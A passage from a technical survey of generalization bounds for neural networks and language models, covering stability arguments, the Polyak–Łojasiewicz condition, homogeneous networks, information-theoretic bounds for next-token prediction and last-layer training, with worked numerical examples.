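The discount in step 3 also deals with random labels. Randomising the labels of a million examples in ten classes changes about 900,000 of them, so the resulting dataset has a weight of e^(−900). In principle, the bound can therefore be small for the true labels even if the same algorithm memorises random ones. But a small bound still requires a lot of stability near the observed data. For a bound of 0.1 with a loss between 0 and 1, the algorithm has to stay fairly stable even after someone replaces up to about 3,900 of the million examples with arbitrary ones. The computation also needs the loss to have a finite range when all n examples can change.

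Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, MNIST and ImageNet, and on hate speech classifiers trained on top of Gemma 4 E2B, Qwen 3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than other bounds with a valid proof. On the synthetic data, the estimated version of Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound consistently fell below the true gap, so it was not an upper bound. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's certified ranges widen with deeper networks and longer training, and can become so wide that the bound is useless. Their theorem also bounds only the average gap over datasets for a fixed random seed, and bounding the gap of a single trained model requires a looser version.

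### Conditions on the shape of the loss

Another way to replace convexity is to assume that training can reach a global minimum. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, observe that SGD with steps as small as c/t may need exponentially many steps to come near a point where the gradient vanishes. Their own analysis puts no limit on the step size. It assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which for an average training loss F is

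½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − min F) for every w.

F has a nonzero slope wherever it is above its minimum, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, but F can be non-convex and have many minimisers.

The proof is short for exact minimisers. Let w minimise F, the average loss on all n examples, and let v minimise F₋, the average loss without the example z. Then

ℓ(v, z) − ℓ(w, z) = n[F(v) − F(w)] + (n − 1)[F₋(w) − F₋(v)].

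The gradient of F₋ is zero at v, so the gradient of F there comes from z alone and has norm at most G/n. By the condition, F(v) − F(w) is at most G²/(2μn²). The same argument at w bounds the second bracket by G²/(2μ(n − 1)²). Together, these bounds show that leaving out z raises the loss at z by at most G²/(μ(n − 1)), half the constant that Charles and Papailiopoulos give. For μ = 0.0004 and the running values, this bound is 0.01. By the leave-one-out argument, the same bound applies to the difference between the expected risk after training on n − 1 examples and the expected training loss on n.

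The argument controls the loss only at the removed example. At other examples, w and v can behave completely differently, because they may be distant minimisers. Bounding uniform stability requires a further assumption, which holds, for instance, if every dataset has a unique minimiser. Charles and Papailiopoulos call this assumption extremely strict, and it generally fails for losses with infinitely many global minima.

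They also study a weaker condition, which requires the loss to grow at least quadratically with the distance from the nearest minimiser. If the minimum training loss is zero and no loss exceeds 1, the stability is at most 2G/√(μn), or 0.2 for the same numbers. They prove that deep networks with linear activations satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition almost everywhere, but such networks can only compute linear functions.

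The theorem also gives a weak bound for networks that can fit random labels, because it uses one μ for every dataset. Suppose a network perfectly fits labels drawn uniformly at random from ten classes, and the loss on each error is at least 1. Leaving out an example then raises the average loss on it from 0 to at least 0.9. So G²/(μ(n − 1)) is at least 0.9, and the bound for the true labels is no better because μ is the same.

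*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, February 2026) keeps the approach of Hardt and colleagues but allows larger steps. It considers networks for which multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^H. For example, a network with three unnormalised layers and the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, has H = 3. Rescaling the weights does not change the sign of the output, so with two labels the predicted label depends only on the direction of the weight vector.

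For H = 3 and the loss max(0, −label × output), a step of size η changes the direction as much as a step of size η‖w‖ would at weights of norm 1. Training on this loss also shrinks the weights, because the gradient has a component along w whenever the loss is positive. If ‖w‖ falls like 1/√t, steps of order 1/√t act on the direction like steps of order 1/t, and the earlier proof applies. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with steps of order 1/√t learned faster and did better than one trained with steps of order 1/t.

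The bound is again a constant times T^(m/(m+1))/n, where m increases with curvature and decreases as label noise increases. For the paper's toy loss with two weights, the constants give m = 34. With a million examples, the bound is at least 0.81 after one pass. After 2.3 passes it exceeds 1.83, the full range of the loss, although the true generalization gap is zero because every example has the same loss.

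The theorem assumes that the training loss never falls below half the lowest possible population loss, measured with weights of norm 1. This excludes networks that memorise noisy labels. Ma and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary, because below that level the gap between training and population loss is at least half the lowest possible population loss. The main theorem also covers only two labels.

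### A language model as a classifier over its vocabulary

A language model is a classifier whose input is the preceding text and whose K labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. The swap argument doesn't work for individual tokens, because tokens in the same text are not independent. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, point out that replacing a token also changes the contexts of the tokens after it. If the documents are independent, we can swap whole documents instead, but then n is the number of documents. For a million tokens in 1,000 documents, using documents instead of tokens for n raises the convex bound 2GB/√n from 0.04 to 1.26.

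Two 2026 papers on next-token prediction use other techniques. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) assume a model of text in which each token has two hidden embedding vectors. The probability of the next token depends on a smooth function of the last few tokens, shared by all documents, and on a second function that varies by document. The learner is the transformer with the lowest cross-entropy on n independent documents of length T. In the theory, it predicts only the last token of each document.

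The proof covers the class of transformers with a finite set of representatives, as in the class-wide margin bounds. The excess risk is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions of the next token, and the bound on it has four terms:

- K/n, the cost of learning the token embeddings
- a term that falls as the number of documents grows, for the shared function
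- a term that falls as documents get longer, because the transformer has to infer the document's own function from its text
- a term that falls as K grows, because more tokens fill the embedding space more densely

With K = 100,000 and a million documents, K/n is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a uniform-convergence result for exact minimisers, so it does not show that SGD needs as much data. Kong and colleagues also warn that their model does not generate text realistically. It keeps all scores bounded, so every token has a probability within a constant factor of 1/K, whereas in real text most tokens are practically impossible at any given point.

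Kavian and colleagues do not assume that the data come from the kind of model being trained. They take N independent sequences of T tokens, in which each token depends only on a limited number r of earlier ones. Their technique limits the gap by the mutual information I between the training data and the learned weights, which measures how much the weights reveal about the data. If all scores lie between −s and s, the expected gap in cross-entropy is at most

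(2s + ln K) · √(τI/(2NT)),

where τ measures how slowly a sequence forgets its past r tokens. K appears only in the logarithm, which comes from the largest possible loss. For s = 10 and K = 100,000 the first factor is 31.5. Even if the tokens are all independent, τ is 4r, because consecutive contexts overlap. With r = 100, a gap of at most 0.1 then requires the weights to contain no more than 0.00000005 nats of information per training token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

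The term I can be infinite for a deterministic algorithm with real-valued weights, so Kavian and colleagues also prove bounds for a compressed copy of the predictor. For a linear next-token predictor with weight norm C and margin θ, the bound on the generalization gap is of order (C²r²/θ²)·√(τ ln(rKNT)/(NT)). K again appears inside a logarithm, but C, like B, has to grow with K if each token must outscore the others by θ in some context. C²/θ² is then about K. With 100,000 tokens and r = 1, the bound requires on the order of 10^14 training tokens to guarantee a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants.

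Their experiments show that a larger gap between training and test loss does not always mean a worse model. They trained transformers with contexts of 2 to 128 tokens on TinyStories, a collection of short stories. As the context grew, the training loss fell faster than the test loss, so the gap widened, but the test loss also improved over most of the range.

### Training only the last layer

If we train only the last layer, cross-entropy is convex in the trained weights again. For the running values, the excess-risk bound for regularised risk minimisation is then 0.028, the same as for any linear classifier with one weight vector per class. The SGD bounds that do not depend on the number of labels also apply, including those for many passes.

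The bounds apply only if the features do not depend on the examples used to train the last layer. Suppose a network has memorised random labels, and we freeze its features and retrain the last layer on the same examples. The features already encode the labels, so the new last layer can reach a low training loss, while its error on new inputs is still 1 − 1/K. The stability proof fails because replacing one example would also have changed the features. With fresh examples the theorem holds, and the training loss is high because the features do not encode their labels. The bounds therefore do not apply to a last layer trained on a language model's features if its training documents were also in the model's pretraining data.

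Even with fresh examples, the guarantee compares the trained layer only with other last layers on the same features, and none of them does well if the features do not separate the right tokens from the wrong ones. The guarantee is also weaker because B grows with the number of tokens and because tokens in the same document are dependent.

A task with few labels avoids the growth of B. The hate-speech classifiers of Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker had two labels and used features from pretrained language models. If such a classifier is a single linear layer, the convex theorem covers it without certification, although the theorem uses the worst-case slope of the loss. The convex theory does not cover fine-tuning, which also changes the earlier layers. Starting close to good weights reduces how far the weights have to move, but the loss is still not convex in those layers.
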